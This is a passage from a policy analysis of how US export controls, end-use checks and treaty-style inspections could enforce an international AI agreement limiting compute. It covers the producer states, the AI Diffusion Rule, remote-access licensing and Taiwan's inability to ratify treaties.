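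On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China but did not explain why. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Most of them were probably unsold, since $2.4 billion would buy only about 90,000 at a commonly reported price of $27,000 each.

US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips stored there had already cleared US export controls. A Chinese import policy meant to help domestic chipmakers was keeping them out of the mainland. By the MIRI draft's figures, 600,000 of these chips working together could exceed its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about half an hour.

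The newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify under the January policy, and some members of Congress want to ban their sale to China by law. BIS has tightened other controls during the truce. On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, it began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS filed the rule three days earlier, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

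Some American controls have lasted despite these reversals. The Huawei version of the FDPR has been in place for more than six years under presidents of both parties, and companies still need a licence to sell AI chips to China. The government gave up a new rule that companies had barely begun to apply, and it relaxed its policy on the H200, which was no longer Nvidia's best chip. But the H200 was still far better than anything BIS had previously allowed Nvidia to sell to China, and an AI agreement would need to limit chips of that kind.

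### Ending a rule, a law or a treaty

BIS can change its rules this quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual requirements to give notice, take public comments and wait before a rule takes effect. A statute such as the MATCH Act would be harder to undo, and a treaty would also have to give other countries time to react.

| | Who can end it | Notice to other countries |
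|---|---|---|
| BIS rule | The administration | None |
| US statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto | None, though a repeal usually takes months |
| AI treaty on the MIRI model | In US practice, the president | 12 months |

A statute can be weak if it lets the president waive its requirements or expires on a fixed date. Congress can make a treaty harder to leave. In 2023 it barred the president from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could give an AI agreement similar protection, though no president has tested the NATO law.

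American ratification may be worth less than it appears, because the United States can later withdraw. In December 2001 it gave six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972. In 2019 it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, accusing Russia of cheating. It suspended its own obligations at once, so the notice period gave Russia little protection. It left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and has withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement twice.

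A treaty still has the advantage that withdrawal is public and usually gives the other parties some months to prepare. BIS can loosen a control by granting more licences, without changing the rule, and US law keeps individual licences confidential. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. A foreign government might learn of such a change only from the press, or after the chips had arrived.

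### Who can rely on a US rule

The FDPR bars TSMC from selling certain chips without a US licence, but it does not require the United States to refuse one. TSMC owes this duty to the US government, which can waive it, and no other country has a legal right to object.

Suppose the United States and China agree to keep AI chips out of non-party states, while Taiwan remains outside the agreement. A Gulf state then offers Washington a large investment in return for 100,000 chips. TSMC could not make the sale on its own, but BIS could approve it within days. China would have given up sales to that country and received nothing enforceable.

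The agreement could solve much of this problem by requiring the United States to keep its export rules and refuse such licences. Ratification would then bind the United States, and the FDPR would only extend that commitment to TSMC. The MIRI draft's presumption of denial already works roughly this way. China would still have to trust American licensing officers or ask for access to their decisions.

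Producer states outside the agreement would get no such promise. The December 2024 rule largely stops SK Hynix from selling high-bandwidth memory directly to Chinese companies. Yet Nvidia could sell such memory to China inside an H200, and the US government collected the tariff. A Korean minister might reasonably ask why Korean companies should give up sales that Washington can allow an American company.

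Relying on US rules also makes the arrangement depend on one government. If the Netherlands and South Korea had ratified an AI agreement and the United States then left it, Dutch and Korean obligations would continue unless those countries withdrew too. If they had relied on US rules instead, Washington could lift those rules, and ASML and SK Hynix would then be free to sell to anyone their own governments allowed.

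## Chips made and used inside allied countries: the AI Diffusion Rule

The controls described so far apply mainly to chips and machines bound for China. An AI agreement on the MIRI model would also limit what Korean or Japanese companies make and run at home. The United States came closest to claiming that kind of authority in January 2025, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide, including in allied countries.

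### The rule of January 2025

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect a week before President Biden left office and gave companies until 15 May to comply. BIS argued that exporting chips or advanced models, even to allied countries with strong export controls, carried some risk of theft or diversion. It therefore required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the chips, but relaxed the requirement for most of the world.

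| Where the buyer was | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| 18 allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence and no limit on quantity for companies based in these countries or the United States, if the buyer signed a certification |
| Most other countries | Small orders exempt; larger ones came out of a national allocation for 2025–2027; approved data-centre companies could get more |
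| China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Strict licensing, as before |

BIS measured chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The standard national allocation was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s.

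A cloud company from an allied country could apply for approval to build data centres in the middle group of countries without using up those countries' allocations. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. A Korean company with 100,000 chips could have put up to 7,000 of them in Thailand. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Approved companies had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, and report regularly to BIS.

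The rule also controlled the unpublished weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit. A special version of the FDPR extended this to models trained abroad by treating a data centre as a "plant" and the weights as its product. If a Korean company trained such a model in Seoul on Nvidia chips, the weights came under the EAR. The company could still train the model and use it at home without asking BIS, but it needed permission to send the weights elsewhere or give them to someone else.

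### What it would have required of the producer states

A company in one of the four producer states could have bought as many chips as it liked. As the owner of the chips, it would have had to certify that, without BIS's permission, it would not:

- rent out enough computing power to train one of the controlled models to a company from outside the listed countries;
- pass the chips to a buyer or use that the EAR already prohibited;
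- pass the chips to any company from outside the listed countries.

These promises would also have applied to chips made in the buyer's own country, because the rule covered in-country transfers. They would have complicated some trade within the EU, since only ten of its 27 members were on the list. A Dutch company, for example, would have needed permission to sell its chips to a Polish one.

The rule did not limit domestic training. Its quotas pushed computing power towards allied countries, where an agreement on the MIRI model would have to restrict it. The rule was useful for an agreement because of the information BIS wanted to collect about where advanced chips were, who used them and for what. A worldwide licence requirement gave BIS a legal reason to ask. This was a step towards a chip register, though BIS would have learned much less about allies than about countries with quotas.

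On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule. BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Chip companies and partner governments had protested, and many of those governments were unhappy about being placed in the middle group. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS removed most of it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which noted that the rule had "never been enforced".

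Before 2025, the FDPR for AI chips applied only to certain destinations and to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, as BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) shows. The Diffusion Rule replaced the list of destinations with the word "worldwide", an important change that the November 2026 rule kept, according to Morrison Foerster.

### A Korean chip in a Korean data centre

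Suppose a Korean company designs an AI chip, has it made in South Korea and runs it in its own data centre there. This is close to real practice, since the Korean start-up Rebellions designs AI chips that Samsung makes. The imaginary chip performs 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 6,400.

The EAR cover this chip. Section 734.9(h) applies to chips on BIS's list of advanced processors if their maker used listed American software or a plant with a qualifying American tool. The list includes any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and every advanced Korean plant has qualifying tools. The section also requires that the chip be "destined to any location worldwide", which includes a data centre in South Korea.

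That alone does not mean the company needs a licence. Since November 2026, the licence requirement for AI chips has again depended on the destination. It covers China and several dozen other countries, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS added because of the risk of diversion. It does not cover South Korea, Japan, Taiwan or the Netherlands.

Even if BIS added South Korea, it could require a licence only for the three acts that the EAR regulate: export from the United States, re-export from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfer, which under section 734.16 requires a new user or a new use. When Samsung delivers finished chips to the company that designed them, that probably counts as an in-country transfer, because BIS's rules for foundries describe such deliveries that way. If Samsung had designed the chip for its own data centre, however,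 neither the user nor the use would change, so there would be no act for which BIS could require a licence.

### Selling, importing and renting out

If the company sells some of its chips to another Korean company, the sale is clearly an in-country transfer. It needs no licence unless the buyer is, for example, on the Entity List or part of a Chinese group. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the licence requirement applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). ByteDance's Korean office would therefore need a licence to buy a chip that Naver, the Korean internet company, could buy without one.

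BIS would have more control over imported Nvidia chips if they needed a licence, because it can attach conditions to licences. In its January 2026 rule on sales to China, BIS required buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and applicants to list remote users from China and seven other places. It could set similar conditions on licences for South Korea, or forbid training runs above a certain size. At present, an ordinary Korean buyer needs no licence, so BIS has no licence to attach these conditions to.

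Renting out computing power is the only activity inside allied countries that BIS now controls. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Seoul or Osaka that it could not buy. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closes this gap by regulating the chips instead of the service. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country.

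The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats this as a change of use that needs a licence, even if the owner had no part in the original sale. The imaginary Korean company would cross the threshold by renting 1,876 of its own chips to Alibaba. Splitting them between two buildings would not avoid this, because BIS adds together the chips in data centres that share work over a network. Companies that were already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. An exception covers the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

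The threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, is far too high for an AI agreement. It is almost fifty times the capacity that the MIRI draft would allow outside declared sites. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s without a licence under this rule and, by the draft's figures for chip speed, reach the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about fifteen days. The rule also depends on the customer's nationality, so a Saudi or Korean customer could rent 50,000 chips without a licence.

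| What happens in South Korea | Act that could need a licence | Licence needed in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A company makes a chip and runs it for itself | None | No |
| A foundry makes a chip for a Korean designer | Probably an in-country transfer | No |
| The designer sells chips to another Korean company | In-country transfer | No |
| The designer sells chips to a Chinese company's Korean office | In-country transfer | Yes |
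| A Korean company imports Nvidia chips for its own use | Export or re-export | No |
| A data centre starts renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company | In-country transfer, through a change of use | Yes |
| A data centre rents the same amount to a Saudi company | Possibly an in-country transfer | No |

### What the allies can build and run

South Korea has the most complete domestic chip industry of the producer states. Samsung makes both HBM and 3- and 2-nanometre logic chips there, so Korean companies could produce an entire AI processor at home, although they would need Dutch, Japanese and American machines.

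Japan is further behind in logic chips. TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, which opened in 2024, makes chips for cars and cameras at 12 nanometres and above. Rapidus, which has heavy government backing, made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in 2025 and has been aiming for mass production in 2027. In Europe, Intel makes advanced processors in Ireland with EUV machines, and TSMC and three European partners are building a plant in Dresden to make older generations of chips. The Netherlands makes the EUV machines but has no advanced logic plant.

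All of these countries can import chips, and several have imported enough to matter to an agreement. The table lists some large projects and how long each would take to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations if all its chips worked together at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each. That is half of an H100's rated speed at low precision. A run in 16-bit arithmetic would take about twice as long, because the chip works about half as fast at that precision.

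| Project | AI chips | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea: Nvidia's planned deliveries to the government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, announced in October 2025 | More than 260,000 | About 1 hour |
| Germany: the JUPITER supercomputer | About 24,000 | About 12 hours |
| Japan: the government-funded ABCI 3.0 | About 6,000 | About 2 days |

The Korean chips will arrive over several years and belong to five buyers, but at the same speed Samsung's 50,000 chips alone would pass the limit in under six hours. The EU also plans several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. The Dutch plans are much smaller, with about €200 million for an AI centre in Groningen. These sites are modest beside the largest American data centres, but if an agreement halted large training runs in the United States and China, any of them could soon train a model that no party was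 allowed to train.

### How far a new rule could go

The Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the EAR, gives the US government power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. These do not include manufacturing a chip or running it for the purpose its owner always intended. BIS therefore cannot cap the number of chips Samsung makes for its own use, order a Korean memory plant to stop production until inspectors can monitor it, or make the Korean government keep a national register. Congress could claim such powers in a new law, but it would not be an export law, and Korean authorities would have no reason to apply it.

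A rewritten rule could still cover much of the second and third tasks of an agreement, limiting use and counting chips, without a vote in the Korean parliament. Few companies make their own chips, so nearly every data centre depends on deliveries that BIS could license. The rule could restore the worldwide licence requirement and make each buyer promise to stay below a training limit and keep records of large runs. For chips already in place, it could copy the November rule and treat a switch to large-scale training as a change of use. A company could argue that it had always meant its chips for training, so BIS would probably have to define the uses in advance.

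The greater difficulty is enforcement against an ally. The Diffusion Rule imposed little on the 18 favoured countries, and the US government dropped it before it applied. A limit on what Koreans may compute in South Korea would be far more intrusive, particularly if American companies did not face the same limit. In the November rule, the US government threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, but the evasion in question is help for Chinese companies, and allied governments have less reason to defend that than their own national projects.

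How far the United States would go also depends on the company. It could stop Nvidia's sales to Naver with little harm to itself, but a denial order against Samsung or SK Hynix would hurt American AI chipmakers, which depend on the two companies for memory.

### Cutting off tools, parts and design software

One could object that the United States does not need legal authority over Korean data centres. South Korea's chip plants need American tools and spare parts, and its chip designers need American software. Washington could threaten the Korean government with cutting off these supplies if anyone in the country breaks the agreement's training limits.

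BIS could do this under existing law by requiring licences to send these goods to South Korea. Design software would be especially easy to control, since customers usually rent it and need new keys when their subscriptions end. Under section 734.19 of the EAR, a new export licence requirement applies to the next key even if the customer got the original software without an export licence. The United States used this kind of pressure on China in 2025, when it required export licences for design software in late May and lifted the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal.

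Cutting off these supplies would affect future chips, but a training run uses chips that already exist. A plant's output might fall within weeks or months without spare parts, and designers would have to stop work on their next chip without new software keys. A data centre with 50,000 installed processors would keep running, and it needs only hours to pass the MIRI draft's limit. At the low-precision speed assumed in the table, even a run a thousand times larger than that limit would take about eight months, and a determined government might be willing to endure the cutoff for that long.

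The penalty would also often fall on the wrong company. If Naver trained a banned model, cutting off etching tools would hurt Samsung and SK Hynix. Nvidia could instead stop selling Naver new chips and software updates, which would be fairer and cheaper, but Naver could keep using the chips and software it already had.

A general cut-off would hurt the United States too. American chip designers would run short of HBM soon after the Korean plants ran short of parts. The Netherlands could respond to a similar threat by withholding EUV machines and the engineers who service them. The United States could bear these shortages more easily if an agreement had already reduced demand for new AI chips, but the same Korean companies also make ordinary memory for phones, cars and servers.

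The threat would work better against a slow, visible build-up. A government that planned to exceed the agreement's limits over five or ten years would need new plants, new machines and several generations of chips, and the United States could obstruct each of them. That is a strong reason for South Korea not to try, since its economy depends heavily on chip exports. The threat does much less to prevent a single large training run on existing hardware, which Washington might not hear about until the model was finished.

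## US end-use checks compared with treaty inspections

The United States would be more likely to learn of a banned training run in time if its officials could visit the plants and data centres involved. They already make about 1,800 end-use checks a year, visiting foreign companies to see whether exported goods are at the locations listed in the paperwork. These checks are the closest thing in US export law to the inspections an AI agreement would need, but each covers only one shipment and requires the consent of the host government and the company.

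### How an end-use check works

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined end-use checks related to Russia and Belarus, breaks the process into five steps.

1. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments or buyers, and submits a proposed check for approval.
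2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the visiting officer arranges a date with the help of the US embassy.
3. An export control officer, usually one stationed at an embassy, visits the company. Sometimes BIS sends special agents instead.
4. The specialist records the result and a supervisor approves a rating. "Favorable" means the company is using the item as the rules allow, "unfavorable" means there are signs of misuse or diversion, and "unverified" means the officer could not finish the check.
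5. After a bad rating, BIS adds the company to an internal watch list. It should also open a preliminary investigation if the rating was unfavourable, or consider the company for the public Unverified List if it was unverified.

During the visit, the officer inspects the item, or the records of what happened to it, to confirm that the company is using it as promised. The officer can ask questions and write down evasive answers, but has no power to search the rest of the building.

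BIS agents can make arrests and carry out searches in the United States, but international law does not let them enforce American law in South Korea without its government's permission. A company there can refuse to let them in unless South Korean law requires it to admit them. If it refuses, BIS can only make it harder for the company to buy goods that fall under US export rules.

### How many checks BIS makes

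BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 came before shipment. The other 1,786 could find a diversion only after it had happened. A bill in the U.S. Congress puts the previous year's total at more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries.

Export control officers made about 88% of the 2025 checks. Axios (2025) reported that 12 of them were abroad in June 2025, which works out at about 135 checks each. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told Congress in July that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted money for 65.

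Even 65 officials could check only a tiny share of American exports. In the 2024 fiscal year, BIS selected 174 of about 1.8 million shipments to China and Hong Kong for a check after delivery, or roughly one in 10,000. Most of those shipments were probably harmless, so it matters more whether BIS picks the right ones than how many it checks. The Inspector General's auditors found that specialists searched millions of records by hand and used different methods, and that one did not know the bureau's targeting guidelines. In 111 of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, supporting records were missing from the central system.

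An AI agreement would require monitoring far fewer sites, since only a few dozen plants make advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory or the packages that combine them. A few dozen more officers might be enough to visit them all regularly. Getting permission for those visits and seeing enough once inside would be harder than hiring the officers.

### The Unverified List and the policy of 2022

BIS puts a company on the Unverified List when it cannot complete a check for reasons outside BIS's control. *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) gives three examples: the officer cannot find the company, the company cannot produce or account for the goods, or the host government does not allow the visit. Suppliers can then no longer use licence exceptions for that company, and where they need no licence, they must get a signed statement from the company before shipping. These restrictions are a burden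 on the company but much milder than those of the Entity List.

On 7 October 2022, the day it issued its first broad chip controls on China, BIS introduced a harsher penalty for companies whose governments obstruct end-use checks. A host government now has 60 days to enable a check after BIS requests one. If it doesn't, BIS may add the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a successful check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List.

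Under the policy, a chipmaker willing to host an officer could lose its American supplies because its government did not answer a request for the visit. That may be unfair, but it gives companies a strong reason to lobby their governments to allow visits.

### Visits to China since 2004

China shows how much these visits depend on the host government. It allowed only a few before 2004, when the two countries' commerce ministries exchanged letters setting out procedures for visits and China agreed to more. According to *Export Controls*, a 2008 report by Congress's audit office, GAO, 62% of the US licences approved for exports of chipmaking equipment and materials to China in 2002–2007 required a check after delivery. GAO could not publish the number of checks that took place because the Commerce Department considered it too sensitive.

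In 2007 BIS created validated end-user status and gave it to a few trusted companies in China, including SMIC. Samsung and SK Hynix later held the same status for their Chinese plants. In return, the first companies agreed to let American officials review their sites. That October, China's commerce ministry barred Chinese companies from hosting foreign officials for export control investigations without its permission. Although the companies had consented, the reviews could not go ahead until the two governments agreed on terms in January 2009. According to GAO, that agreement is classified.

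Cooperation later broke down again. Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, told Congress that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before the October 2022 policy (Axelrod 2023). On the day it issued the policy, BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List, including the memory maker YMTC. For organisations already on the list, the second 60-day period began immediately, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

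China soon began to allow visits. In December 2022 BIS removed a net 25 Chinese parties from its lists after successful checks, and moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because it could not check them. It took another 27 Chinese parties off the Unverified List in August 2023, according to BIS's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023). Axelrod counted more than 130 completed checks in China in the first year of the policy. China also dropped most of its Covid restrictions that winter, which made visits easier, but the threat very likely contributed to the increase in checks.

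BIS's follow-up was weaker. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong between the 2020 and 2024 fiscal years. The number of checks approved each year rose from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023. But 23 checks never took place, and BIS's managers did not know until the auditors told them. BIS had left another 76 open past its own deadlines, half of them for more than a year. It agreed to improve its supervision but objected to the auditors' wording because checks are only one part of its enforcement work.

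In 2022, the United States got access to sites in China without a treaty, which is encouraging for an AI agreement. But China could stop the visits again. The threat of US export restrictions would also be less credible against Samsung or SK Hynix, because American chipmakers need their memory chips.

### Inspection rights under treaties

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under agreements with each country. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the material there, and leave cameras and seals to monitor it between visits. They usually give 24 hours' to a week's notice, and can make some visits unannounced. Most countries have also accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to some undeclared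 places.

The IAEA carries out roughly 3,000 inspections and other field visits a year at about 1,300 facilities and other locations. That is not many more visits than BIS makes, but the IAEA returns to the same places and can build up a full account of each one.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger tool for suspected cheating, called a "challenge inspection". Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory. The inspected country has no right to refuse, but it can protect trade secrets, for example by covering equipment. A three-quarters majority of the treaty's executive council can stop an abusive request, but only within twelve hours.

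No country has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, perhaps because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing. The United States also weakened the right to these inspections with its 1998 implementing law, which lets the president refuse one that may threaten national security. American chemical companies handle the treaty's routine reports and inspections partly through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) sets aside about $3.6 million for this work.

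The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, borrows from both systems but goes further. Its inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to AI chips, because they could learn little from a short visit about how a data centre is used.

| | BIS end-use check | IAEA routine inspection | Chemical weapons challenge inspection | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | None without consent | Agreement with the country | Treaty, with no right to refuse | Treaty |
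| Notice | Negotiated; penalties possible after 60 days | 24 hours to a week; some visits unannounced | 12 hours before arrival in the country, then up to 108 hours before entry to the site | Continuous at declared sites; 24 hours for suspected ones |
| Scope | One shipment | All declared nuclear material | The whole site, with some secrets protected | Chip production, AI chips and their use |
| Continuity | Usually one visit | Repeated visits, with cameras and seals | Up to 84 hours | Continuous |
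| Who gets the findings | BIS | The IAEA and, for a breach, its 35-country board | Both countries and the executive council | The agreement's technical body and its council |
| If refused | BIS can restrict the company's supplies | Breach by the country, which the board can report to the UN Security Council | Breach by the country, which can also reach the Security Council | Breach by the country, with sanctions or action to disrupt its AI project |

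Fast inspection matters more for AI than for chemical weapons, because chemicals can leave traces for weeks while a company can delete a model and its records in minutes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, up to five days can pass between notice of an inspection and entry to the site. By the MIRI draft's figures, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations four times in those five days. In the 120 days before BIS moves a company to the Entity List, the same data centre could reach it about a hundred times.

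A treaty right does not guarantee entry either. In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites in North Korea, which refused and later built nuclear weapons. But the refusal breached North Korea's treaty obligations, and the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council within weeks. If South Korea stayed outside an AI agreement and turned away a BIS officer, it would not be breaking any commitment.

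### Counting chips at two Korean plants

Suppose an inspector wants to know how many AI chips two South Korean plants helped supply last quarter, and what the plants' own AI computers are running. One plant makes high-bandwidth memory, and the other packages that memory with processors.

An inspector with rights like the IAEA's would compare the two plants' records. Suppose the memory plant shipped 800,000 stacks to the packaging plant, which used 760,000 of them to make 95,000 processors with eight stacks each. If another 16,000 are in storage or were scrapped, 24,000 are missing. That is enough for 3,000 processors. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, together they would have nearly 190 times the capacity that the MIRI draft allows outside declared sites. To find the gap, the inspector needs both plants' records for the same period and a count of the stock at the start and end of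 it.

A BIS officer could not do this with an end-use check. At the memory plant, the officer could confirm that an American etching tool had arrived and was making memory. At the packaging plant, the officer could perhaps trace one batch of memory stacks, because the FDPR brings them under US export rules. The officer could ask about total output, but the companies would not have to answer.

A chip register would need information about individual customers that foreign chipmakers might well decline to provide. In 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked chipmakers for details of their stocks, sales and customers. Samsung and SK Hynix replied but withheld confidential information about individual customers, even though the department had warned that it might make disclosure compulsory.

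A US officer doing an end-use check in South Korea could find the Nvidia servers listed in a shipment's paperwork and compare their serial numbers. But the officer would have no right to see the logs that could show what the servers were running. Inspectors under the MIRI draft could stay on site and find out, if South Korea had accepted inspections.

### Licence conditions, audits and location checks

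The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could make access a condition of supply by restoring a licence requirement for allied buyers of AI chips and exempting those that accept visits. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS already lets American companies receive AI chips in Malaysia and four other countries without a licence if it gets certain reports. An access condition could cover a whole data centre and its logs instead of one shipment. It would still depend on the host government, as SMIC's case showed.

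The condition could also require the company to admit international inspectors instead of American ones. US nuclear exports are a good precedent. In the 1950s the United States sold reactors and nuclear fuel abroad on condition that American inspectors could check their use. From 1963, starting with Japan, it handed much of this work to the IAEA through three-way agreements. The IAEA still inspects particular facilities in India, Pakistan and Israel, none of which has joined the NPT, and it works in Taiwan under a special arrangement. Supplier pressure can therefore produce international inspections without ratification of the main treaty, but a government still has to sign some form of agreement.

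Audits would be easier to arrange, because companies already let accountants see their production and sales records. The November rule makes data centres, foundries and chip exporters investigate their customers, including who owns them. Foundries and packaging companies must also presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS could extend these duties by requiring companies to count memory stacks and finished processors each quarter and have an outside auditor confirm the count. The weakness is that the company would choose and pay the auditor. Seagate's managers also had full access to their own plants and still misread the rules.

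A third option is to check the chips' locations remotely. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Seoul gets a reply within three milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, so it is not in China. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install.

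The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for exported AI chips. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement, and sellers would have to report chips that had moved without permission. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026.

Location checks could detect smuggling much sooner than a visit, and they need no officer in the country. But a check on a chip in Seoul would give the same result whether the chip was recommending videos or training a banned model. Memory stacks can't report their location, so the checks couldn't find the 24,000 missing ones until someone built them into processors. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that would show how the chips are used as well as where they are.

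### Findings that only the United States holds

Even if BIS could see everything at the two Korean plants, China would have to trust BIS's account of the results. A 2025 law requires BIS to report on its checks every year to committees of Congress, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). No foreign government has a similar right to receive reports. BIS also treats much of this information as secret, and had the Inspector General black out parts of the audit on China.

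China would have reason to suspect that the United States was overlooking violations by an ally or by an American company's customer. The Korean companies would have a different worry, because American officials who counted SK Hynix's output would learn a great deal of use to Micron, its American competitor. An international agency could reduce both concerns, though not remove them, by employing inspectors from several countries, binding them to secrecy and letting a government reject individual inspectors.

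Other countries also remember that in February 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons programmes. A month later the IAEA reported that its inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and they were right.

The United States could share its findings with the agreement's technical body, but the other parties could not tell what it had left out. Location checks are easier to share, because servers in several countries could query the same chip and compare the responses. Other American findings would be most useful as leads for inspectors. In 1993 the IAEA's board saw American satellite pictures of the suspected North Korean sites, but the agency still demanded access to the sites. The agreement's inspectors could not demand access in a chip-producing country that had not accepted inspections.

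## Taiwan: controlling TSMC's output without a treaty signature

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it probably could not ratify an AI agreement, even if its government and parliament wanted to, because hardly any large treaty is open to it. It therefore probably could not give inspectors a right of entry through ratification, as South Korea could. US export rules would replace ratification by the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea because those countries might refuse or delay it, but for Taiwan the agreement needs a substitute in any case.

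International inspection in Taiwan already has a precedent in nuclear material. IAEA inspectors have checked Taiwan's nuclear sites for more than fifty years, although Taiwan lost its place in the agency in 1971.

### Why Taiwan cannot ratify

Taiwan's government, officially the Republic of China, held China's seat at the United Nations until 25 October 1971, when the General Assembly gave it to the People's Republic of China. Only about a dozen states still have diplomatic relations with Taipei. Only states can join most large treaties, and the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official records of many of them, follows the 1971 decision. Taiwan's parliament ratified the two main UN human rights covenants in 2009, but the UN refused to accept the ratification documents.

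Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and objects to anything that treats it as a state. When the People's Republic joined the NPT in 1992, it called the Republic of China's 1970 ratification "illegal". In an assessment that the White House sent to Congress in 2014, the State Department wrote that Taiwan therefore cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Wassenaar Arrangement or the other three export control groups.

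If China ratified an AI agreement, it might argue that its ratification covered Taiwan. But Beijing does not govern the island, which has the world's most important chip plants, and could not make TSMC report its wafer output.

### Where TSMC makes its chips

TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Most AI chips come from versions of its 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support, according to If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Nvidia's newest chips have since moved to a 3-nanometre process, but production is still concentrated in Taiwan, so inspectors would have few plants to visit.

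TSMC does not publish its output by plant, so the shares below are rough estimates. Its first Arizona plant was designed for about 20,000 wafers a month, while its 5-nanometre and newer lines together probably process more than 300,000.

| Location | Processes | Status | Share of TSMC's output at 5 nm and below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | All, including 3 and 2 nm | In production | 90% or more |
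| Arizona | 4 nm, with newer ones planned | First plant in production since late 2024 | Perhaps 5–10% |
| Kumamoto, Japan | 12 nm and above | First plant in production since late 2024 | None |
| Dresden, Germany | 12 nm and above | Under construction | None |

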